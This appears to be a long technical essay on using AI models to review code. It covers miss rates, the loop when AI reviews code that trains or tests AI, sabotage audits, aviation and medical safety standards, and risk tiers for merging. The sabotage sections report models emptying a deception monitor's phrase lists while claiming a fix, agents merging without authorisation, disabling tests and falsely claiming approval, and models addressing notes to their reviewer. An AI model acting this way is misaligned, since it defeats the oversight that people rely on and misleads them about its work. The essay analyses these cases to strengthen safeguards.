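Suppose the model misses 20% of defects, a person misses 50%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.17. About 13% of defects then get past both, so the person catches roughly a third of what the model missed, despite finding far fewer defects overall. This assumes that the person reads the code before seeing the model's report. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, people who started from GPT-4's review added only about 8 percentage points to the share of issues it had found. For the dosing routine, the person should work out a few doses from the requirement and check the code against them before opening the model's review.

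## When the code under review trains, tests or runs the reviewer

If an AI reviewer misses a defect in the program that trains the next reviewer, the next reviewer may be worse at its job, and it will then check further changes to the same program. A missed defect in a medical pump's software may harm patients, but it doesn't make the reviewer any worse.

Anthropic already uses existing Claude models to help develop new ones, according to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Claude models generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents on the company's systems and help assess whether new models are aligned, that is, whether they pursue the goals their developers intended. Claude also writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster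 than expected*.

### Where a missed fault comes back

| Code under review | Immediate effect of a missed fault | Effect on later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | The next model learns from wrong examples or earns reward for the wrong behaviour | It overlooks defects that its training never taught it to report |
| Tests that judge models | A weak model scores well | The company adopts a worse reviewer without knowing it |
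| Monitors that watch models | Agents' mistakes and misconduct leave no record | People lack the examples that would reveal what the reviewer misses |
| Software that serves the reviewer | The reviewer loses context or gives worse answers | Every review suffers at once, including the review of the fix |

Changes to serving software affect the reviewer fastest. The March fault in Claude Code would have made a reviewer lose its earlier reasoning when it resumed an old session. For its April postmortem, Anthropic reran its Code Review service on the pull requests that caused the fault. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the repositories it needed for context, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is a good reason to review old changes again when a better reviewer becomes available, though it is only one bug and Anthropic already knew which changes to examine.

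The clearest case of a model working on the code that tests it is in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, the company used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it, but did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6.

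An older model also helped to check the rewards used in training. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 the full training codebase and asked it to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or sweeping attempts to change the world. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 puts the highest score at 18, excluding a small minority of environments on which the grader failed to run. This is reassuring if Opus 4.5 can recognise such an environment. Giving it environments designed to encourage power-seeking would test that. The question was also narrow, so a low score does not mean that an environment's own scoring works. Anthropic's review in April flagged many of its environments for other faults.

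Monitors can fail without anyone noticing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the problems Anthropic disclosed in August. Such a gap in monitoring also removes the evidence people would use to improve the reviewer.

### Honest errors that feed back

A model that debugs its own evaluation can distort the score without bad intent. Suppose it answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a faulty grader misgrades 5% of both the correct and the wrong answers. The grader rejects 35 correct answers and accepts 15 wrong ones, so the model scores 68% instead of 70%. If the model investigates only the failures, it will fix the 35 mistaken rejections and leave the 15 mistaken passes, which raises the score to 71.5%, above the correct 70%. Whoever debugs an evaluation should also check a sample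 of the passes.

A simple model shows when such errors build up from one reviewer to the next. Let m be the current reviewer's miss rate, b the miss rate its successor would have if no missed faults affected its training, and k the share of the current miss rate that carries over:

next miss rate = b + k × m

If b and k stay constant and k is below 1, the miss rate settles at b / (1 − k). With b at 10%, it settles at 12.5% when k is 0.2, 20% when k is 0.5, and 100% when k is 0.9. An independent check that catches half of the faults the reviewer missed would halve k. If k started at 0.5, the miss rate would then settle at about 13% instead of 20%.

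The value of k is unknown and probably differs between kinds of defect. For ordinary bugs, feedback has not outweighed progress, since the best scores on CRBugBench rose quickly during 2026. But that progress could hide a modest carry-over, and the benchmark omits undiscovered silent faults in training code.

There is better evidence of unintentional errors in automated checks of a company's own models. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. To find them, the company had scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of relevant records. The company found these records, which contained a fourth incident,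 in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This wider search is much stronger evidence than the earlier one, but the company began it only after discovering the gap while preparing records for an outsider.

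### Training a model to satisfy its reviewer

A different problem arises when the reviewer's verdict becomes a reward in training. The model that writes the code then learns to avoid the defects the reviewer catches, but has no such reason to avoid those it misses. Suppose the writer initially produces 100 defects of a kind the reviewer catches 95% of the time, and 100 of a kind it catches 20% of the time. Training removes 90% of the first kind and none of the second:

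| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easily caught defects | 100 | 10 |
| Defects the reviewer usually misses | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer's recall | 57.5% | 27% |
| Defects that escape | 85 | 80.5 |

The code now has 110 defects instead of 200. But the reviewer's recall has halved, even though the reviewer hasn't changed, so almost as many defects escape as before. A team that relied on the old recall figure would expect only about 47 of the 110 to escape. In practice, training might also make the second kind of defect more common, if code containing those defects was approved more easily.

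Models sometimes learn to address whoever is scoring them. For example, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because of notes addressed to "the reviewer". Anthropic considers the spread of reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) the main foreseeable way that dangerous goals could emerge in the near future. It found no significant increase in such behaviour in Opus 4.6 over earlier models, apart from a moderate rise in over-eager actions when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

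These observations don't show how much a code reviewer's recall falls when its verdicts are used to train the model that writes the code. The lower recall of OpenAI's reviewer on Codex's code is consistent with such a fall, but also with the simpler explanations already discussed, such as harder tasks. A direct test would train two copies of a model, only one of them with the reviewer's scores as a reward, and compare the reviewer's recall on their code. Until such results exist, a team should avoid using the same reviewer to check its merges and to train the model that writes its code. OpenAI separates the two roles, which reduces this risk, though two reviewers from one company may still miss the same bugs.

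### Deliberate sabotage

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It considers routes such as holding back effort on safety research, leaving backdoors in code for future models to use, and poisoning those models' training data. Anthropic's February risk report also covers models that pursue dangerous goals only occasionally, and unintentional mistakes in high-stakes settings.

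Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of consistent dangerous goals. When its researchers tried to create misaligned models, small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. This is moderately reassuring, although most of those experiments used older, less capable models.

However, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models showed some of the relevant behaviour, covertly changing code or mislabelling records to influence what happened later. Mislabelled records could matter a great deal if they became training data. The simulations show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do in ordinary work.

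*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from real use. About 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success. Some agents merged changes without authorisation, disabled tests after reasoning that they should not, or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. These agents may have just been trying to finish the task, so the 2% figures are not rates of sabotage. But a false claim of approval can let a fault through whatever the motive, so the merge system should take approvals from the review system's records and ignore what the change's author reports.

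### An audit of three saboteurs

Treutlein and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's audit of new models would expose one that was sabotaging the company. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code, and trained three copies to sabotage Anthropic's work. They trained one on examples of egregious sabotage and the other two on examples from a model told to be subtle. They also trained one of those two on invented documents describing why Claude had turned against the company. Two harmless models served as controls.

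An automated auditor used about 700 different instructions to produce about 2,100 records of the models at work. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs.

| | Saboteurs identified |
|---|---|
| Automated auditor alone | 1 of 3 |
| Automated auditor with a human | 3 of 3 |

Bowman put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for each control. The automated auditor almost always pointed out the sabotage in its summaries of individual records, but for two of the models this evidence did not show up in the overall report or the average scores. Bowman found it by reading the records with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

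Such cases are easy to miss in an average. If 20 of 2,100 records deserve a score of 10 for misconduct and the rest average 2, those 20 raise the overall average by less than 0.08 points. In this experiment, the controls also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

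In one record, a model had to repair a crashing program that monitored other models' output for signs of deception. The model stopped the crashes by emptying the lists of phrases the program searched for, and reported that the service was fixed. A person who read the change would quickly notice the emptied lists. A test that sent the monitor a message it must flag, like the one proposed earlier for the safety filter, would also quickly reveal the problem.

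The result supports having a person read the worst individual findings, but it is weaker evidence about how many saboteurs an audit would catch. Although the audit caught all three, the miss rate could still be as high as 63% even if they are treated as independent cases, and they all came from the same base model. The saboteurs were not trained in concealment and sometimes stated their aims outright. The audit also examined the models' behaviour in constructed tasks, so it does not measure how well anyone would find sabotage in a pull request.

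### What Anthropic relied on in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic required human review of pull requests. Claude also reviewed them, but its findings did not block a merge. A fault that weakened Claude as a reviewer therefore could not remove the human check, though it could still mislead a person who relied on Claude's comments.

In its August report, Anthropic lists pull request review among its "blocking interventions", along with sandboxing and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These measures can stop an action before it takes effect, whereas most of the company's monitoring relies on records examined afterwards. By October, the Claude Code team was letting Claude's findings block merges and was merging some low-risk changes without human approval, though Osmani, Lunt and Wang write that changes to some parts of the code always need a person.

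This shift matters because Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk depends on human involvement. In its February report, the company considered serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it, but highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Claude Code, which is only one of the company's codebases, is probably between these two cases. As models become more capable and people read less of the code, the argument that sabotage is very unlikely gets weaker.

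METR reviewed several of these assessments, including the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most with Anthropic about the alignment tests, whose results could look better than they should if the model recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is not available when a model writes and reviews code inside the company before release.

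METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of the February report's section on automated research but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that models could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. This affects the self-review loop because faster research means more generations of reviewer in a year and less time between them to notice a fault.

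Anthropic's August report raised the rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", a change the company attributed to uncertainty. Anthropic also asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5, with access to the company's code, documents and internal messages, whether the draft report left out or misrepresented anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began with an acknowledgement of a conflict of interest. A model with that much access might find an omission, but its approval is weak evidence because the risk being assessed includes its own possible misalignment.

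In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models had limited abilities, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it requested no redactions.

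METR had much more access to internal data for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. All these reviews judge overall risk, so a team cannot use them to estimate the recall of pull request review.

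### Why a tool cannot certify its own lineage

Compilers pose a similar problem, because programmers usually compile each new version with the previous one. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could carry a hidden behaviour that was absent from its source code and pass it on to every later version. Reading every line of the source would not reveal it. Using the compiler to check itself would not help either, because the check would rely on the same compromised program.

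In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a way to detect this with a second compiler, which he later developed in his doctoral thesis. Let A be the compiler in question, s its source code and T a compiler from a different origin. Write C(s) for the program that compiler C produces from s. If A is a faithful product of its source and reproduces itself exactly, so that A(s) = A, the check has three steps:

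1. Use the second compiler on the source to produce X = T(s).
2. Use X on the same source to produce Y = X(s).
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A will usually contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But both should do what s specifies, so they should produce identical output when they compile the same source. If Y and A match, A corresponds to its source, unless T shares the hidden behaviour. T can have other flaws as long as it compiles s correctly. Wheeler demonstrated the method on several compilers, including one he knew was corrupted.

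The method has two limits that matter for AI reviewers. It checks only that the program matches its source, so it doesn't catch bugs in the source itself. It also requires exact reproducibility, which training a large model usually lacks. If two companies trained models on the same data, the weights would differ even if neither model was faulty, and comparing them could not show which differences were faults.

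Some evidence suggests that models can also inherit traits that are not visible in their training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on another's output could acquire the other's preferences even when the output, such as lists of numbers, had no apparent connection to them. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, did not occur when the two models had different starting points. Treutlein and colleagues suggest it as one possible explanation for a saboteur model that stated its aim when they prompted it in an unusual way. Reading the training data may therefore not be enough to detect inherited traits when a model with the same starting point produced it.

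### Safeguards from outside the loop

Wheeler's method works because one step uses a tool that is independent of the compiler being checked and its ancestors. A team can apply the same idea to a model reviewer, but this will provide evidence rather than proof.

A company should start by protecting the files where a change could weaken later checks. These include the code that calculates rewards, the graders and answer keys for evaluations, the monitors, and the reviewer's instructions and settings. Agents may propose changes to these files, but a person who did not request the change should read and approve each one. The list of protected files and the merge rules need the same protection. If an urgent fix goes in before anyone has read it, as could easily happen when a model debugs its own evaluation before a release, the team should treat the resulting scores as provisional until a person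 has read the fix and rerun the evaluation.

For these files, a second reviewer should come from another company or predate the change. A model whose training ended last year cannot have inherited a fault introduced this month. The older model should also run on a saved, older version of its serving software, because a fault there could affect both old and new models. Older models usually miss more, as Opus 4.6 did with the March bug, so the team should use one in addition to the newest reviewer. If either reviewer raises a serious concern, a person should decide what to do.

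The team should also keep a fixed set of known defects outside the repositories that models can read or train on, test every new reviewer on it, and compare each result with the first reviewer's as well as the previous reviewer's. Suppose recall starts at 80% on 300 defects and falls by two percentage points with each new version. The standard error of a single result is about 2.3 points, so each drop could look like noise. After five new versions, recall would be down to 70%, a difference much harder to attribute to chance. New defects can go into a separate set so that the original comparison stays the same.

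Finally, the team should make as much of the process reproducible as it can. Training may vary from run to run, but a grader that uses fixed rules should give the same scores to the same saved answers every time. Before changing such a grader, the team can compare the old and new versions on several thousand saved answers, as with the pump's dosing code. A person should then read some of the answers whose scores rose and some whose scores fell. An outside auditor with the saved answers, the code and the exact software versions can repeat the calculation on separate machines without having to trust the model that wrote or reviewed the grader.

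## What safety standards let an automated reviewer do

In aviation, medicine and other regulated industries, a company has to show an authority that its software is safe, usually by following a standard that lists the evidence required. The company therefore cannot decide alone how far to trust a model reviewer. A team can generally use a model to look for extra defects without qualifying it first. But if the model's output replaces a required check, the team also needs evidence about the model.

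### From a hazard to a list of checks

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for aircraft software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to meet its rules, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

Engineers first work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, and the level determines which objectives the team must meet. An objective is a result the team has to demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with its requirements. The counts in this table come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools:

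| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Coverage the tests must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statement |

Only Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Level D software needs tests against its high-level requirements but no review of the source code, and Level E has no objectives.

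In DO-178C, independence means that someone other than the author does the check. This is weaker than requiring two checks that fail for different reasons, since a colleague with the same training may make the same mistake. Level A requires independent checks that the code complies with its detailed requirements, fits the software's architecture, and is free of problems such as arithmetic overflow. At Level B, only the check against the detailed requirements must be independent.

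DO-178C's definition of independence also allows a tool to do the work of the human checker, so the standard does not rule out an automated reviewer in principle. The definition does not specify whether a second session of the model that wrote the code counts as independent. The evidence on shared mistakes gives an authority good reason to decide that it does not.

In *Explicate ’78*, written for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C. They point out that the standard's objectives are binding but the activities it describes for meeting them are not. A team may use a different activity if the certification authority approves it, and review by an AI model could be one.

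Showing that the substitute is good enough is difficult. Holloway and Graydon found that the standard rarely explains why the evidence it requires should be sufficient. It gives no figure for the share of defects a human review should catch, so a team that wants to replace the review has no stated target to meet.

### When a reviewer needs qualification

DO-330, the companion standard to DO-178C, sets out how to qualify a tool. Qualification is meant to ensure that the tool provides "confidence at least equivalent" to the process it eliminates, reduces or automates, according to a passage of DO-178C quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

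Consider a change to a flight-control routine. At high speed, a large movement of the elevator (the surface that pitches the nose up or down) could damage the tail. The routine already limits this movement when the aircraft is airborne and flying faster than 250 knots. The change makes it apply the same limit when the airspeed reading is invalid. The software is Level A, and the qualification the team needs depends on how it uses the model:

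| How the team uses the model | DO-330 criterion | Qualification level |
|---|---|---|
| The model comments, and an engineer still does the whole required review | None | None |
| The model's clean result replaces the engineer's review | 3 | TQL-5 |
| The clean result also justifies dropping some tests | 2 | TQL-4 |
| The model edits the code, and nobody verifies the edit | 1 | TQL-1 |

TQL-1 is the strictest level. The FAA's circular sets lower requirements for less critical software under criteria 1 and 2. Criterion 1 falls to TQL-4 at Level D, and criterion 2 requires only TQL-5 at Levels C and D. Criterion 3 always requires TQL-5.

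A model that only adds comments needs no qualification because the required review still takes place even if the model misses a defect. This holds only if the engineer reads as carefully as they would without the model, so they should finish the required review before opening the model's report.

A team cannot avoid having to qualify the model just by checking its comments. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper by a user group with no power to set rules, independent verification has to confirm the activity that the tool automates. Even if all five of a model's comments are correct, an engineer has to review the code to confirm that the model did not miss a sixth defect.

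TQL-5 has 14 objectives, compared with 76 for TQL-1, and requires no evidence about how the developer built the tool. A commercial model therefore would not be disqualified because its training process is secret. The team using the model would have to define what it must do in the team's own process and show that it does so.

TQL-4 would be much harder. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that it requires a description of every function in the tool, details of its architecture, and verification that the tool meets its requirements. Nobody could write such a description for a general-purpose language model. TQL-4 is stricter because DO-178C relies on several successive checks, and a criterion 2 tool removes one of them. Pothon notes that a team without the evidence for TQL-4 can still qualify a tool at TQL-5 if the team claims credit only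 for the item the tool checks. For the elevator change, that would mean keeping all the tests.

### The checks for one change

The next table covers the main checks for the elevator change, though not all 71 objectives. "Assist" means a model helps the person responsible, "repeat" means the model does the check again as an extra, and "replace" means the team relies on the model's result instead of doing the check.

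| Required check | Independence at Level A | What a model or other tool may do |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what the change affects | Not specified | Model may assist by listing affected requirements, code and tests |
| Review the software requirement against the system's requirements | Yes | Model may repeat; it may replace only if qualified |
| Review the code against its detailed requirements | Yes | Model may repeat; it may replace only if qualified |
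| Check the code against the coding standard | No | Model may repeat; a qualified rule checker may replace |
| Look for overflow, uninitialised variables and similar errors | Yes | Model may repeat; a qualified sound analyser may replace the parts it covers |
| Review the test procedures and expected results | Yes | Model may draft tests and repeat the review |
| Run the tests and explain any failures | Yes | Model may assist by suggesting causes |
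| Measure MC/DC | Yes | Model may propose missing tests; a qualified coverage tool may replace manual measurement |
| Audit whether the team followed its process | Yes | Model may assist by gathering records |

Conventional tools can already replace some of the manual work, because people can specify exactly what the tools must report. No company appears to have announced a language model qualified to replace either of the reviews against requirements.

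An unqualified model can still be very useful. For example, the airspeed sensor's software might keep sending the last good reading for two seconds after the sensor fails, and mark it as valid. The elevator code would still meet its requirement to apply the limit whenever the reading is marked invalid, so it should pass a review against that requirement and the tests derived from it. But a model with access to the sensor's software might detect the two-second gap. The team could then correct the requirement without claiming credit for the model's review.

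### Cars, industrial equipment and medical devices

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, takes more account of the checks that come after a tool. The team first asks whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error or miss one. A reviewer whose verdict the team relies on could clearly miss one. The team then judges how confident it is that the rest of its process would prevent or catch the tool's mistake. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), which needs no qualification, medium confidence gives TCL2, and low confidence gives TCL3.

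A car maker could therefore replace a human review of braking code with a model and argue that later tests would catch whatever the model missed. If the assessor agreed, the model would need no qualification, whereas DO-330 would require it for the same replacement. The argument is sound only if the tests catch the defects the model misses, and a high overall detection rate does not show that they do. A team claiming TCL1 should use known defects to measure how many of the model's misses the tests catch, especially if the same model wrote the tests.

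At TCL3, for the most safety-critical vehicle functions, ISO 26262 favours validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard over relying on a record of past use. Nobody has developed a leading language model to a safety standard, so validation is the realistic route. LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* lists some of the documents that aviation teams prepare, including operational requirements and a verification plan.

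Under IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, a tool is in class T2 if it could fail to reveal an error and in class T3 if its output could end up in the running program. A reviewer that only comments is therefore in T2, and one that edits code is in T3. Both classes require documentation of the tool's behavior and an assessment of how it could fail, but only T3 requires evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation.

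For medical devices, IEC 62304 (2006, amended in 2015) leaves more of the method to the manufacturer. For Class C software, which could contribute to death or serious injury, the manufacturer chooses how to verify each unit and sets the acceptance criteria. Where relevant, these criteria must cover matters such as the order of events, fault handling and boundary values. The infusion pump's repeated dose is a fault in the order of events, so the verification should address it explicitly.

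A pump maker could include a model in its chosen method, but would have to justify it to the regulator. ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, also requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality systems, in proportion to the risk. US regulations have incorporated this standard since February 2026. The extra freedom to choose a method does not make replacing a human review any safer, and it means the manufacturer must supply more of the justification.

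### Obstacles to replacing a required review

Qualifying a tool under DO-330 starts with its operational requirements, which define what the tool should do and the limits of its coverage. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a formal verification tool, adds that a team needs a plan for verifying the tool, a process for handling its faults, and control over which version developers use. All of these requirements are hard to meet when the tool is an AI model that reviews code.

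A coding-rule checker might be required to report every function that calls itself, while a model might be required to report every way the code fails to meet its requirements. Nobody can list all of those ways in advance, so tests of the model can cover only examples. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists the lack of a prior specification, limited test coverage and unpredictability among the problems of verifying AI systems.

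A team can narrow the task by writing specific rules, which worked well in OpenAI's tests. But the more precise a rule is, the more likely it is that a conventional analyser could apply it with certainty. A better candidate for AI review is a narrow task that depends on meaning, such as checking that each sentence of a requirement has matching code. Level C software would be a sensible place to start, because fewer of its checks need independence and a missed defect should do less harm.

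The model's output may also vary between runs, and DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed qualification only for tools that gave the same output for the same input in the same environment. A team can come close to this by fixing the model, its settings and the hardware, and can log every run so that an auditor can repeat it. This makes the review reproducible, but a model that misses a defect once will then miss it every time. Logs help most after someone discovers a defect that the review missed, because the team can find every other change that the same model version approved.

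Even then, it is hard to say what was wrong with the model. The maker of a conventional analyser can warn that version 4.2 ignores a certain kind of loop, so users know to check those loops by hand. A model may catch an event-order fault in one file and miss a similar one in another, so the team cannot clearly define where to trust it.

Updates are easier to control, but a fixed model name is not enough, because the supplier can still change the software that runs the model. Faults introduced this way made Claude's answers worse in August 2025. For verification tools qualified under DO-178B, the FAA's circular calls for an impact analysis and reverification or requalification when the tool or its operating environment changes. To keep the whole system fixed, a team would probably have to run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

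That model would soon be out of date. *ESBMC* notes that each release that changes a tool's capabilities may need requalification, which is already a serious burden for a research tool. Delaying updates to a model reviewer also means missing defects that a newer version would catch. A team could keep a frozen model for any check that earns credit and run the newest one beside it for extra findings. The newest model would not need qualification for that use.

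The remaining obstacle is the miss rate. If qualification means providing at least as much confidence as a human review, a model can miss some defects, since people miss many too. A team could test its engineers and the model on separate, comparable sets of 300 planted defects. If the engineers found 70% and the model 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 3 to 17 percentage points in the model's favour. Such a comparison is practical, and it is the best argument for letting a model replace human review.

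Testing an automated reviewer on planted defects would not be enough by itself to qualify it, because planted defects may differ from real ones and the model may miss more of the defects that a similar model introduces. Qualification also normally requires a tool to meet each of its requirements, and a tool that failed a fifth of its tests would normally not have done so. An authority would first have to accept a statistical requirement, such as finding at least 90% of a defined class of defects with 95% confidence, and decide which classes allow no misses.

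### Why testing cannot make up for a weak review

Two papers from 1993 show why testing the finished software, however thoroughly, cannot make up for a poor review in the most critical systems.

Rapita Systems lists maximum rates for dangerous failures of aircraft systems of 10^-9 per flight hour for Level A, 10^-7 for Level B and 10^-5 for Level C. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to the software itself, but software that fails more often than the system's limit can prevent the system from meeting it.

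If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is:

e^(−λ × T)

To rule out a rate of λ or higher with 95% confidence, this probability has to be 5% or less, which gives:

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

| Level | Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Test time without a failure, one machine | With 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^-9 | 342,000 years | 342 years |
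| B | 10^-7 | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| C | 10^-5 | 34 years | 12 days |

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used calculations of this kind to argue that testing cannot establish such low failure rates. They also considered combining several versions of a program. The combined failure rate would be tiny if the versions failed independently, but Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown that they may not. Measuring how often the versions fail together, at such low rates, would take as long as testing the whole system directly.

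Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what someone with no strong prior opinion should believe after a successful test. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is roughly:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a period of operation without a failure, the chance of another equally long period without one is only 50%. After a year without a failure (8,766 hours), the chance of a failure in the next hour is about one in 8,767, or 114,000 times the Level A target. Someone could be confident of meeting the target after such a test only if they were almost confident of it beforehand.

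Computers can run small routines much faster than real time, which weakens the argument about test duration. If the elevator routine runs 50 times a second, it runs 5.4 × 10^14 times in three billion flight hours. A thousand processor cores, each completing ten million runs a second, would complete that many in 15 hours. But the simulated inputs would have to match real flights extremely closely, including rare combinations of sensor faults. If nobody had thought of the two-second delay in reporting an invalid airspeed, the simulation would probably omit it too.

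The safety case for Level A software depends on several imperfect checks of different kinds, so a reviewer does not need a miss rate of 10^-9. Human reviewers have far higher miss rates than that. No test of the finished product can show that one of these checks was unnecessary.

### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gave its clearest statement on AI tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is very close to DO-330's existing approach and suggests that EASA does not intend to ban AI tools or exempt them. The paper states a position and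 does not change any rules.

US policy from the same period is less informative. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, reported that the FAA had forbidden its staff to cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. The notice behind this policy, the FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), was due to be cancelled on 23 March 2026. It applied only to the agency's employees and contractors, so it does not show whether the FAA would accept a manufacturer's AI review as evidence.

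Standards bodies are working on more specific rules. TR 5469 already has categories for AI used only during development, but when it was published in 2024 it had no suitable set of requirements for AI that existing standards and additional methods could not adequately cover. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will include requirements for using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The part containing examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, so the series is not yet settled guidance.

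Most recent attention has gone to AI inside the aircraft. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for such AI, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency had not published its responses to comments by September, and that a second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reports that a later extension is planned to cover generative AI. In June 2026, ELISA listed ED-324/ARP6983, a separate industry standard for AI in aviation, as planned for the end of the year.

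Having a language model review the elevator software does not bring that software under these product rules, because the aircraft would carry no AI. Both kinds of rule matter if a model reviews the code that trains an AI system for the cockpit. EASA notes that the behaviour of a machine-learning system cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. A silent fault in the training code could therefore undermine the evidence for the product, even if the software installed in the aircraft ran as designed.

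## Deciding which changes may merge without a human reader

Safety standards don't cover a good deal of code, including an aircraft maker's website and most machine learning infrastructure. For such code, a team can use its own judgement to sort changes into risk tiers, which determine how much human review each change gets, and let the safest changes merge without any.

### Setting up the tiers

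A team should write its rules down before the first unread change merges. Otherwise the amount of review will depend on how busy people are that week.

1. List what the change could break. Start with everything that uses the changed code, and note the worst plausible effect, who would notice it, how soon, and what it would take to undo. Renaming a notification from "completed" to "done" looks harmless until the list includes the service that listens for the old name.
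2. Assign the tier according to the worst effect on the list. The number of changed lines is a poor guide, since one line can stop a pump's alarm. A model can help with the sorting, but it should only be able to raise a tier that a fixed rule has set, never lower it.
3. Decide what evidence each tier needs, as in the table below.
4. Name the files that always need a person. They include dosing code, the protected training and evaluation files, and the tier rules themselves. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a two-tier policy that treats the script for sorting changes as high-risk, so nobody can loosen the criteria without human approval.
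5. Limit how many unread changes can merge each day, and decide in advance what will stop them. If a faulty kind of change merges 10 times a day and the team takes a week to notice, it has 70 changes to undo. At 2,000 a day, it has 14,000.

| Tier | Which changes | Evidence before merging |
|---|---|---|
| No reader | Someone would notice a fault within hours and could undo it cheaply | Tests that run the changed lines, a completed model review with no open findings, and a rollback that the team has tried |
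| One reader | A fault would be expensive, or could stay silent | The same, plus a reader who did not write or request the change and who finishes before opening the model's report |
| Two readers | A fault could injure someone or do other permanent harm | The same, with two such readers and the full list of test evidence for dangerous code |

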